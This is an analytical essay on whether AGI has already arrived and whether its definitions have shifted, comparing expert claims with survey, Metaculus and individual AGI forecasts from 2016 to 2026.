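Other machines do some physical work well. The AGI Society cites Waymo's driverless cars, whose crash rates researchers have compared with those of human drivers. Driving is a common job, so the cars count towards the 2016 definition of HLMI. However, they don't help Astra meet Müller and Bostrom's definition, because Astra doesn't drive them.

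## Whether AGI has already arrived, and whether the goalposts moved

People who think that AGI has already arrived mostly argue from what the term means. Their argument has three premises:

1. "AGI" originally meant intelligence that is general, whether or not it is better than people's.
2. Current AI models are general in that sense.
3. The stricter requirements in many later definitions are not part of the concept.

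If all three are true, AGI is here. Few people state the full argument, and those who have announced AGI's arrival rely on different parts of it.

### Who says that AGI is here

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Google executive Blaise Agüera y Arcas (whom Musser interviewed) and Stanford computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared the chatbots to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. Modern computers are far faster and more reliable, but people still regard ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer because users could program it for many kinds of problem. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reasoned that the chatbots were likewise an early form of AGI, even though they invented citations and made arithmetic mistakes.

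"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here," a 2023 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, describes five ways in which language models were already general. The models covered any topic that people write about online, performed many kinds of task, worked in dozens of languages, and followed instructions for tasks they hadn't been trained to do, and some could also handle images and sound. The essay emphasizes the ability to follow new instructions, which researchers call in-context learning and which a chess program lacks. For example, a user can define "equiantonyms" as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, and a model can start looking for some without further training.

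Agüera y Arcas later told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. To predict the next word, a model needs knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Musser points out that human minds work differently, since people who lose language to brain damage may still be able to do maths or play chess.

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego made a similar case in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026. According to an account by the university's Erika Johnson, they require breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within them. They consider three levels of evidence: adequate conversation; expert work, such as winning olympiad medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discoveries. They argue that models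 had reached the first two levels, and that the third can't be necessary because few people reach it. An OpenAI model has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, so AI has arguably reached the third level in mathematics too.

Later that month a programmer published *AGI is Here* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, about two weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The post uses the criteria its author would "probably" have given in 2018: an AGI can think, plan, achieve goals, and "meaningfully attempt" most tasks a person can do. Hindsight may have shaped this list, because the author reconstructed it in 2026. The last criterion is lenient, since a system can attempt a task and fail. The author calls the result "minimum viable AGI" and accepts that it falls well short of what people usually imagine.

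The claims of September 2026 came with less argument. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day see GPT-6 Astra as the arrival of AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He added "I think we're there", but left others to decide (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). His one stated reason was that Astra can operate a computer and get through spreadsheets and forms, often faster than a person. Days later NVIDIA's CEO, Jensen Huang, agreed (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Neither defined AGI, so it is unclear which of the three premises they accept.

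| Who | Systems they count as AGI | What they consider sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | The leading chatbots of 2023 | Competence at a wide range of tasks, including new ones |
| Chen and colleagues, February 2026 | Leading language models of the time | The breadth and depth of an individual person |
| *AGI is Here*, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 | Thinking, planning, achieving goals and attempting most human tasks |
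| Brockman and Huang, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Not stated |

These claims support each other less than they seem to. If the chatbots of 2023 were AGI, then AGI arrived before Astra. Anyone who thinks Astra was the first AGI must be using a higher threshold for AGI than Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, and so can't rely on their argument as it stands.

### Did "AGI" originally mean generality?

The history of the term supports part of the first premise. In 2007, Pennachin and Goertzel contrasted AGI with narrow AI and didn't require it to outperform people. But early descriptions also included more than breadth. Gubrud's 1997 paper described systems that rivalled the human brain, and Goertzel's early description included self-understanding and autonomy.

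Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, adds reliability to the definition. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, he defines AGI as flexible, general intelligence that is at least about as resourceful and reliable as a person's. Marcus reports that he consulted Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who had helped to coin the term, and that both approved the definition. Their approval is good evidence of what they meant by AGI in 2022, when Marcus drew up the definition, but weaker evidence of what they meant in 2002, when no program was capable enough for its reliability to be the main question.

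By 2023 other researchers also included a level of ability in the definition. *Position* (2023), which introduced Google DeepMind's five levels, describes AGI as a term for a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. It reports that "some even assert" that current models are AGIs.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to Chen and colleagues, objects that they slip from discussing general intelligence to using the term "AGI". The two can differ, much as a crow is a black bird but not a blackbird. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig similarly appeal to the everyday meanings of "general" and "intelligence". A machine might have general intelligence in that everyday sense and still not be what any forecaster of 2014–2020 meant by AGI.

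### Are current models general?

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the second premise within a week of the 2023 essay. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had written that the models could competently do almost any information task that people can do in words, if someone can measure the results. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus and Davis (2023) replied that the models couldn't reliably multiply five-digit numbers, follow the rules of chess or write a biography without making things up.

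Failures at multiplication are a poor argument against models that now prove new theorems, but the concern about reliability is still reasonable. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published the day Astra was released, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and said the key question was how robust its abilities were. He expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. METR's measurements give this some support, since the tasks Astra can complete reliably are much shorter than those it can complete only some of the time.

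Chen and colleagues answer that people also have false memories and biased judgement, so mistakes don't rule out intelligence. That is a good reply to anyone who demands perfection, but Marcus requires only that a system be about as reliable as a person. The reply counters his definition only if models make serious mistakes about as rarely as people do.

Other critics focus on what AI can't do. Toby Walsh told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One commenter on *AGI is Here* argued that AGI "can't have exceptions", and would call an AI narrow if it couldn't do a computer task that a typical person can.

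This rule would exclude some people. Someone with severe dyscalculia may be unable to compare two prices reliably, which most adults can do, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. So a few gaps don't settle whether a model has general intelligence, though many gaps, or gaps in abilities that most others depend on, would count for more. Another commenter on the post thought the models were much less competent outside programming, which the post's author used them for every day.

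Marcus and Davis also argued that having many uses is different from being intelligent. People developed graphics chips for video games and later used them to mine cryptocurrency, and the web began as a way to share scientific papers and became a place to shop. Neither is an AGI. But people had to write new software for each of those uses, while a language model can take on a new task from a description. The comparison leaves out this ability, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought most important.

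Goertzel objects that Astra lacks a creative spark. Chen and colleagues require only competent creative work, which is all that most people manage. Goertzel was judging Astra by what it added to his own work, and a system could be as creative as a typical adult without adding anything original to the work of an experienced AI researcher. But Goertzel helped to popularise the term "AGI", and his view that Astra doesn't have everything it needs makes it harder to defend the arrival claim as a return to the pioneers' meaning.

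Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do, and from far less text. Taken literally, this standard requires superhuman learning, so the first premise rules it out. A weaker version would require a system to learn roughly as efficiently as a person. Current models seem to fail it, because they are trained on vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Astra, however, learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people. Whether models learn efficiently therefore depends on whether one counts their training or only what they do afterwards. Defenders of the claim that AGI has arrived could compare training to human evolution, which also took a very long time, but evolution didn't give people factual knowledge of subjects such as law.

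Training also usually ends before people start using a model. The lack of continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills on the job, is perhaps the most serious objection to the second premise. One commenter on *AGI is Here* doubted that larger models would solve this problem and thought a good solution could take six months or six years. Until then, a model relies on what fits in its working context, plus summaries and stored notes. Another commenter thought notes, saved skills and groups of cooperating agents already amounted to a weak form of continual learning.

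The two sides can agree on the facts and still disagree about AGI because they define it differently. A person with severe amnesia, for example, may reason and converse well but be unable to remember what happened an hour ago. Most people would call this person intelligent, but few would expect them to learn a new profession. A model with the same limitation could qualify as AGI if the term means having intelligence, but not if it means being able to learn any job that a person can learn.

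Physical work divides opinion in the same way. *AGI is Here* admits that the models can't make a peanut butter sandwich but attributes this to the software and equipment around them. It predicts that they could do it "given a few weeks and some advances in robotics", though those advances may be the hard part. Chen and colleagues point out, more convincingly, that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. His example is strong evidence that intelligence doesn't require control of a body. But a machine with Hawking's mind and no body still wouldn't meet definitions based on work, such as the 2016 version of HLMI, because it couldn't do physical jobs such as installing a kitchen.

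### Which requirements are part of the concept?

The third premise seems right about some requirements. Chen and colleagues reject profitability, perfect reliability, instant learning and revolutionary discoveries as requirements for general intelligence, and nobody would use these to decide whether a person is intelligent. They suspect that industry leaders' interest in profit has distorted the standard. General intelligence may lead to speed, efficiency and profit, but a system could be generally intelligent without them.

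But not all strict requirements were added later. In 1997, Gubrud already expected advanced AGI to take over industrial and military work, and Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005. The requirement that AGI be able to do most jobs is therefore about as old as the term, even if the pioneers of the 2000s put less emphasis on it.

Removing the economic requirements doesn't show that AGI has arrived either. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance expert at the University of Sydney, questioned in Information Age why economic value should define general intelligence at all. But she also rejected "generally smarter than humans", a definition OpenAI has used, because it doesn't specify which humans, at what, or with which tools. She concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI on the public evidence because no definition was stable enough to judge it by, though strictly that is a reason to withhold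 a verdict rather than to answer no.

OpenAI's phrase also creates a problem for Brockman. A system with general abilities at an ordinary human level wouldn't be "smarter than humans." If Brockman had the company's definition in mind, the argument from generality wouldn't support his claim, and he would have to show that Astra is smarter than people in general.

Defenders of the third premise sometimes discuss their critics' motives instead of their objections. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give four reasons why people are reluctant to accept that AGI has arrived: doubts about the tests, loyalty to other theories of AI, a wish to keep human beings special, and fear of the economic effects. They consider the first partly justified. The other three may explain why somebody resists the conclusion, but they don't show that the objections are wrong. Similarly, a financial interest may explain why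 somebody selling AGI announces its arrival, but it doesn't show that the claim is wrong.

### The AI effect

The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thinks people downgrade such abilities to mere mechanical skills to preserve humanity's distinction. Chess is the usual example. Many people treated it as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat the grandmaster Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which it became much less important in discussions of intelligence.

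The article also imagines showing today's AI to people in 1995. After seeing programs converse fluently about science, translate speech in real time and write a serviceable will, most of them might well call the programs' intelligence humanlike. Yet there was little news coverage when GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025.

That reaction may be less inconsistent than it looks. People in 1995 would probably have assumed that a program that could draft a will could also manage a client's affairs for a year, because a person who can do the first can usually learn to do the second. By 2025 people had used these programs and knew that they could have one ability without the other. The first impressions of people in 1995 would be good evidence of how impressive the technology is, but not of whether it has the abilities they would have assumed.

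### When changing a test is fair

Most tests of intelligence are stand-ins for abilities that are hard to measure directly. Examiners can't watch someone practise law for 20 years before giving them a licence, so they set an exam and assume that people who pass it can usually do related work. Changing a test is fair when a system passes it but other evidence shows that the system lacks the ability the test was meant to measure. Such a change improves the measurement while keeping the same aim, whereas moving the goalposts means changing the aim.

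The bar exam is a case where changing the test is a fair correction. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated version, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged in 2023 that the models of the time were not fully qualified to be lawyers. They noted that developers can tune a model narrowly to the kinds of question on an exam, and cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Replacing the exam questions with a month of supervised legal work would make the test harder, but it would still measure the ability to practise law, and a competent human lawyer could pass it.

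This correction doesn't undo the result. Anyone who predicted that AI would pass a bar exam was right, because the prediction was about the exam. Only someone who used the exam as a measure of legal ability has reason to look for a better test.

Deep Blue's victory showed that a machine could play chess brilliantly without being able to do anything else, so it was fair to drop chess as a test of general intelligence. It does not follow that people need no intelligence to play chess.

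Suppose, for example, that a critic uses PhD-level problems to test whether AI can reason like a scientist, and once the models pass, requires a revolutionary discovery. This raises the bar unfairly, because nearly all working scientists would fail the new test too. The critic is now comparing AI with the greatest scientists. A new test would be reasonable if it covered something that ordinary scientists do and the models can't, such as noticing that an instrument is faulty.

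Some critics require a system to pass a test and also to have a particular design, such as one that manipulates symbols according to rules. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call this "prescriptive" criticism. They reply that a good test should be sufficient by itself, and that if a test isn't, critics should improve it.

Marcus has long argued that AI needs symbols, so his reaction to Astra helps show whether he moved the goalposts. He wrote that Astra builds symbolic models of unfamiliar environments and called this "extraordinarily" vindicating, but he still didn't accept it as AGI because nobody knew how robust the ability was. The definition he published in 2022 already included reliability, so his standard hasn't changed on this point. He and Davis had also proposed concrete tests, including following the plot of a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and turning arbitrary written proofs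 into a form that a computer can check. Astra helped to do the last of these for the Navier–Stokes proof, but the test requires doing it for arbitrary proofs. If AI passed all the tests and Marcus then required something else, the charge that he moved the goalposts would be much stronger.

### Lowering the bar

Musser thinks AI researchers used to redraw the boundary between machines and people after each advance to keep the two apart, but that the leading labs are now trying to remove it. Marcus and Davis made the same complaint about the 2023 essay, which they called an "epic act of goal-post shifting". By their account, Legg also thought the essay had lowered the bar.

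A definition can also fairly set a lower bar. Pennachin and Goertzel didn't require an AGI to pass the Turing test, because a machine can be intelligent without passing for a person. It is similarly fair to leave physical work out of a definition of intelligence, as Chen and colleagues do. But it would be unfair to drop physical work from the 2016 definition of HLMI and then announce that AI had met the researchers' forecast, because they were forecasting machines that could do every task.

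Marcus accuses AI companies of lowering the bar for AGI to make money. He objects to the definition in OpenAI's charter because a company could meet it by building a separate specialised system for every job, without building anything general. He objects even more to the reported $100 billion profit test, by which, he writes, Apple's iPhone achieved AGI long ago. The second objection is stronger. The first is a fair criticism of the charter, but he wrongly presents the charter as a departure from the definition that he and others settled on in 2022, four years after OpenAI published it. The charter may still have departed from the pioneers' emphasis on flexible thinking.

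Jensen Huang's statements are a clearer case of lowering the standard for AGI. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026), he first announced in March that AGI had arrived, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. He also said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not NVIDIA. In August he told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. In September he announced its arrival again, and mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of NVIDIA's chips and would soon have 400,000 more.

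Calling a system AGI "for certain tasks" drops generality, the one requirement nearly everyone agrees on. The pioneers introduced the term to distinguish general systems from those that do only certain tasks, so by Huang's August usage Deep Blue might qualify for chess. AGI also couldn't arrive in September if it had already arrived in March. Huang may have had a consistent definition in mind, but he didn't give it. His interest in selling chips doesn't make him wrong about Astra, but it is a good reason to want a definition before accepting his word.

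Brockman also had a commercial interest, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft no longer depended on AGI, so announcing it had no contractual downside. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) argues that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI loses nothing by using it as one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

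People can also have non-financial motives for declaring that AGI has arrived. *AGI is Here* announced its arrival in the hope of alerting people to the risks of AI and leading them to act, perhaps by coordinating a pause. A commenter warned that the announcement could have the opposite effect, because people who heard that AGI had arrived and were underwhelmed might ignore later warnings.

### Why nearness makes the line harder to find

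Some of this disagreement would exist even if nobody had a stake in the answer. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to the Bay Area as the destination of a long drive. "The Bay Area" is precise enough for a driver leaving New York, because the routes to San Francisco and San Jose are the same for thousands of kilometres. Near the end, the driver needs an address, and the passengers may disagree about whether they have already arrived.

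Whether "human-level AI" included plumbing or learning on the job made little difference in 2014, since no system was close to any version of it. By 2026, AI systems appear to have met some versions, while others could be decades away. Vague terms were good enough when every version was far off, so the older forecasters weren't necessarily careless. The vagueness matters now because readers want to know whether the forecasts have come true.

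According to a commenter on *AGI is Here*, Toby Ord has used a similar image, in which friends walk up a mountain into cloud and none of them can identify the step at which they entered it. They may not need to identify it, but they should rope themselves together once they can't see far ahead. Another commenter suggested replacing the question of whether AGI has arrived with specific thresholds, such as an AI that could stand in for a junior remote worker, or one that could copy itself to a new server and earn enough to pay for its own computing. These would be easier to recognise than AGI, and the commenter thought in early 2026 that no model had reached them.

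Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that vagueness, which people could fix by agreeing on a definition, is only part of the problem. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested" concepts, mostly from politics, art and morality, whose proper use competent speakers never stop disputing. Calling something art both describes and praises it, so two critics can agree on every fact about a painting and still disagree about whether it is art. "Intelligence" also combines description with praise, has many components, and changes as new cases appear. Aguilera Briones doesn't claim that it meets all of Gallie's conditions. One condition is that the rival parties recognise a shared example of the concept, which is uncertain for AGI, although many of them use human intelligence as their example.

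Aguilera Briones illustrates the problem using the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim was supported under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychological tests or learning efficiency. It couldn't be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Astra's results might change the conclusion for definitions based on learning efficiency, but they wouldn't show which kind of definition is right.

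An announcement that AGI has arrived, if accepted, can raise a company's value, bring regulation forward or delay it, and change what governments buy. People with different interests and values therefore have reasons to prefer different definitions, and better test results alone are unlikely to make them agree.

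## Separating changed beliefs from changed definitions

People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived can still agree on whether forecasters have changed their minds. They can compare forecasts that answer the same question at different times, which doesn't require choosing a definition of AGI. If the question also changed, they can sometimes work out how much of the difference in dates comes from changed beliefs and how much from changed wording.

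### Splitting a change of date in two

Grace and colleagues put both of their main questions to AI researchers in 2016 and again in 2023, which gives four dates:

| 50% year | 2016 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2061 | 2047 |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 2138 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast dates for both HLMI and FAOL moved earlier. But a journalist who treated both terms as "human-level AI" and compared the 2016 date for HLMI (2061) with the 2023 date for FAOL (2116) would wrongly report that researchers now expect it 55 years later.

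The journalist changed the question and the survey at once. The remedy is to change one at a time, by way of a third date. Going through HLMI in 2023 gives:

2116 − 2061 = (2047 − 2061) + (2116 − 2047) = −14 + 69 = 55

The −14 compares answers to the same question, so it is the change in belief. The 69 compares two questions in the same survey, so it is the effect of the wording. Going through FAOL in 2016 gives a different split:

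2116 − 2061 = (2116 − 2138) + (2138 − 2061) = −22 + 77 = 55

The change in belief is now −22 years. The two splits disagree because the gap between the questions shrank from 77 years to 69, as researchers changed their views about how much later FAOL will come than HLMI. Only the split that goes through FAOL counts those eight years as a change in belief. Neither split is more correct, so it is best to report both figures and say that changed beliefs moved the date 14 to 22 years earlier.

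Sometimes the order even determines whether changed beliefs appear to move the date earlier or later. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL. Changes in belief between 2016 and 2022 therefore moved the date one year earlier on the HLMI question but 26 years later on the FAOL question. When the two splits disagree like this, the surveys don't support any simple claim about timelines.

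Years may also be the wrong unit for comparing these shifts. Measured from 2023, the HLMI forecast went from 38 years away to 24, a cut of 37%, while the FAOL forecast went from 115 years away to 93, a cut of 19%. The FAOL forecast moved by more years but by a smaller percentage.

Most comparisons lack a third date that would show how much of the change comes from the definition. The AI Futures Project's median of 2030 for HLMI, for example, covers only cognitive tasks, so the looser wording alone could explain the early date. An earlier date for a stricter definition would be better evidence of changed beliefs.

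### The researcher surveys from 2016 to 2023

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% year | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% year | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% year | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% year | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

There is little sign that researchers in 2022 expected faster progress than researchers in 2016 had. The 50% date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Even that change may not be meaningful, because Grace and colleagues first reported the 2022 survey's date as 2059, then changed it to 2060 after small corrections to their code and data. The 50% date for FAOL moved later over the same period. The HLMI dates of the 49 researchers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed in both 2016 and 2019 also moved later, though chance could explain that.

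Over the next 14 months, which included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the forecast for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. Grace and colleagues tested the FAOL change among the respondents who gave years and found it statistically significant (p = 0.005).

Grace and colleagues contacted more than three times as many people in 2023 as in 2022. The wider pool doesn't explain the earlier date forecast in 2023, since researchers who had published at the original two conferences answered much like the full sample.

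That check doesn't rule out a change in the mix of people at those two conferences, but such a change couldn't plausibly have moved the date by 13 years. Respondents educated in Asia gave HLMI dates 11 years earlier than everyone else's, so if their share had risen by 20 percentage points, the combined date would have moved by only about two years. The comparison with 2016 is less secure. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a 44-year gap that year between respondents educated in Asia and those educated in North America, so even a modest change in the mix could have mattered.

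Whether timelines shortened between 2016 and 2023 also depends on which probability is compared. The 50% year for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but the 10% year moved from 2025 to 2027. The 10% year could move later even as researchers grew more optimistic, because by autumn 2023 most of the period up to 2025 had passed without HLMI, and they could no longer give it much chance of arriving by then. The 10% year was still closer in 2023, at four years away instead of nine.

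The method of combining answers also has to stay the same. Adamczewski combined the 2023 answers about HLMI and FAOL into a single 50% date of 2073. A reader who compared that with the published 2022 HLMI date of 2060 would conclude that the forecast had moved 13 years later, when the HLMI forecast had in fact moved 13 years earlier.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that Katja Grace ran the survey again in 2024 with almost identical questions, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". The 2023 dates reflect opinion from before the AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

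### Metaculus and the expert panel

Metaculus has a longer-running source of fixed-wording forecasts, its question about the first "general AI system". The question opened in August 2020 and its text hasn't changed since. Three readings show how the forecast has moved recently:

| Date of reading | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | October 2026 | 4 April 2030 | April 2038 |
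| 26 October 2026 | March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 |
| 6 December 2026 | Not recorded | 15 April 2030 | Not recorded |

The median lengthened by seven months between February 2025 and October 2026, then shortened by almost as much in the next six weeks. The table has no figure for late 2025, when Wiblin recalls many people's timelines getting longer. The median may well have lengthened further in that period and then shortened again.

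The medians for February 2025 and December 2026 are only 11 days apart, but forecasters who had learned nothing new about AI should have moved their date later. In February 2025 they gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive by October 2026. Once that month passed without it, a consistent forecaster would drop that 25% and spread the probability over the remaining years. The new median would be the date by which the old forecast had reached 62.5%, halfway between 25% and 100%. A straight line between the old 50% and 75% dates puts this in April 2034, though the true figure would probably be a year or so earlier because such curves usually flatten out over time. The actual median in October 2026 was November 2030, so forecasters had come to expect general AI some two or three years sooner than their old views implied.

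This calculation assumes that the system hadn't already appeared by October 2026. Metaculus could still decide that it had, but its forecasters thought this unlikely. The number of forecasters had also grown from about 1,500 to 1,900, and the newcomers may have been more optimistic.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided changes in both the wording and the group when it repeated a question to its panel. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, as a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times:

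| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed roughly half of the gap between the two groups. Members of the public barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. These net changes are small, but 15% of participants rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

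This is good evidence that the panel came to expect more of AI, but it isn't a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A panellist might have raised their answer because they expected AGI sooner, or because they thought the same technology would matter more. The panel was first asked about AGI in 2026, so its median answer of 2050 can't be compared with an earlier one.

### Individual forecasters

Tracking one person's forecasts over time rules out changes in who answered, but people rarely keep the same definition for long. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the forecast history of two of the group's members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The last row of the table applies the shift of about 1.5 years given in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

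| When | Kokotajlo's 50% year | Lifland's 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

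The early rows mix several targets. Kokotajlo's dates from 2018 and early 2020 are rough conversions from a 30% and then a 40% chance of human-level machines by 2040. His November 2020 forecast of 2030 is for a "point of no return", after which people could no longer change how things turn out. That point could come before AI matches people at everything, so the 20-year drop during 2020 is partly due to the change of target. Lifland's date from 2021 was for transformative AI.

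The entries since April 2025 are easier to compare because the group has used the same definition of AGI throughout. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. During 2025 both forecasters moved their dates later, Kokotajlo by more than two years and Lifland by about four. In the first months of 2026 both moved them earlier, mainly because coding agents were improving faster than they had expected.

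The largest recent change came in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by then was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November the whole group thought the same milestone was likely to arrive during 2027, so the change was in their beliefs and not in the definition.

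For AGI, the group now gave a 35–65% chance of arrival before 2028, which puts Kokotajlo's 50% date back at around 2028. His timeline had therefore hardly changed since April 2025, but had shortened by about three years since January 2026. Because the result depends so much on the starting date, a claim about a trend needs more than two forecasts.

The assumptions behind the forecasts also changed during this period. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead announced that all their forecasts would now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. They acknowledged that they had previously been unclear about this and that members of their group had made different assumptions. Like the 2026 panel's condition that AGI arrives before 2100, this assumption can move a forecaster's 50% date without a change in belief.

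Newspapers made the 2025 lengthening look larger than it was. According to the AI Futures Project, several of them compared the group's earlier *most likely* year with a later median. In a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median. Someone might think 2027 the most likely year for AGI and still see only a 35% chance of it arriving by the end of that year. Comparing 2027 with that person's median would show a delay even if they had never changed their mind. The articles also attributed the default forecast on the group's website to Kokotajlo, but it was based on Lifland's estimates.

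Shane Legg has given 2028 as his middle estimate since at least 2011, when he described the target as human-level AGI. By 2023 he was describing it as a machine that can do the cognitive things people typically can. The later description excludes physical work, which the earlier one didn't mention, so his target has probably stayed about the same or become slightly easier.

Since 1999, Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI for 2029, but he has used more than one criterion. His first was passing the Turing test, which machines have already done on a lenient reading of the test, and that would make his date too cautious. His 2005 criterion was the full range of human intelligence, and that forecast is still open.

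Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra both moved their forecasts earlier. In 2023 Hinton said he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years or more away, but now thought it could take 5 to 20 years. Both estimates were about the same thing, so this looks like a real change of mind. In 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. One of her several reasons was that she now had a more specific and somewhat lower bar in mind. Part of the ten-year change therefore comes from the definition, which readers could not have known from the dates alone.

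A real change of mind can also come long after the evidence for it. Wiblin describes how pessimistic people were about AI in October 2025, even though a broad index of test scores had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks many of the changes in November 2026 corrected people's earlier failure to respond to evidence they already had. Changed beliefs therefore don't show that AI progress sped up when the forecasts moved.

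### Same words, different readings

A question's meaning can change even when its wording stays the same, because readers can come to understand the words differently. This drift is hard to detect because the text doesn't show it.

A change in how people read the definition of HLMI could push forecast dates in either direction. Workers who use AI raise the human standard that HLMI has to meet, which makes it harder to reach. But people's idea of the machine may have changed too. A researcher in 2016 might have pictured HLMI as a collection of robots and specialised programs. By autumn 2023, the same researcher had probably used ChatGPT and might have pictured a much better chatbot, which would seem closer even if they had learned nothing new about robots.

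The meaning of "timelines" has also changed. In the older surveys, the forecast date was usually for a machine that could do people's work. Mowshowitz writes that "timelines" now typically refers to some form of superintelligence, AI that can do nearly everything better than you can. Other people use it for the time until AI takes over AI research, until a point of no return, or until everyone is dead. If someone's timeline was 20 years in 2018 and is now five years for a harder target, comparing the two numbers understates how much their beliefs have changed.

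AI Impacts tested its survey by asking people to say aloud what they thought each question meant as they answered. This works well for finding confusing questions, but it reveals drift in definitions only if someone repeats it years later and compares the results. A more direct test would be to describe the same imaginary machine in every survey, such as one that does all desk work but can't wire a house, and ask whether it counts as HLMI. If more people said yes over time, that would be evidence of drift.

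Questions that specify tests, such as those on Metaculus, leave less room for definitions to drift, but what a fixed question measures can still change. The Metaculus question on general AI requires a system to pass four tests, and current models can probably already pass the ones on exam knowledge and programming. The forecast depended on progress in all four areas in 2020, but it now depends mostly on whether one system can also assemble a model car and get through a two-hour conversation with suspicious judges. News about robotics should therefore move the median forecast more than it used to, and news about exam scores should hardly move it.

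### Why HLMI moved 13 years and narrow tasks moved one

Respondents to the 2022 and 2023 surveys may have interpreted the same definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differently. The forecast date for HLMI, which requires machines to be able to do "every task", moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys. Dates for the 32 specific tasks included in both surveys, such as folding laundry, moved only 1.0 year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. A change in interpretation would produce a pattern like this, because "every task" is much more open to interpretation than a task like folding laundry.

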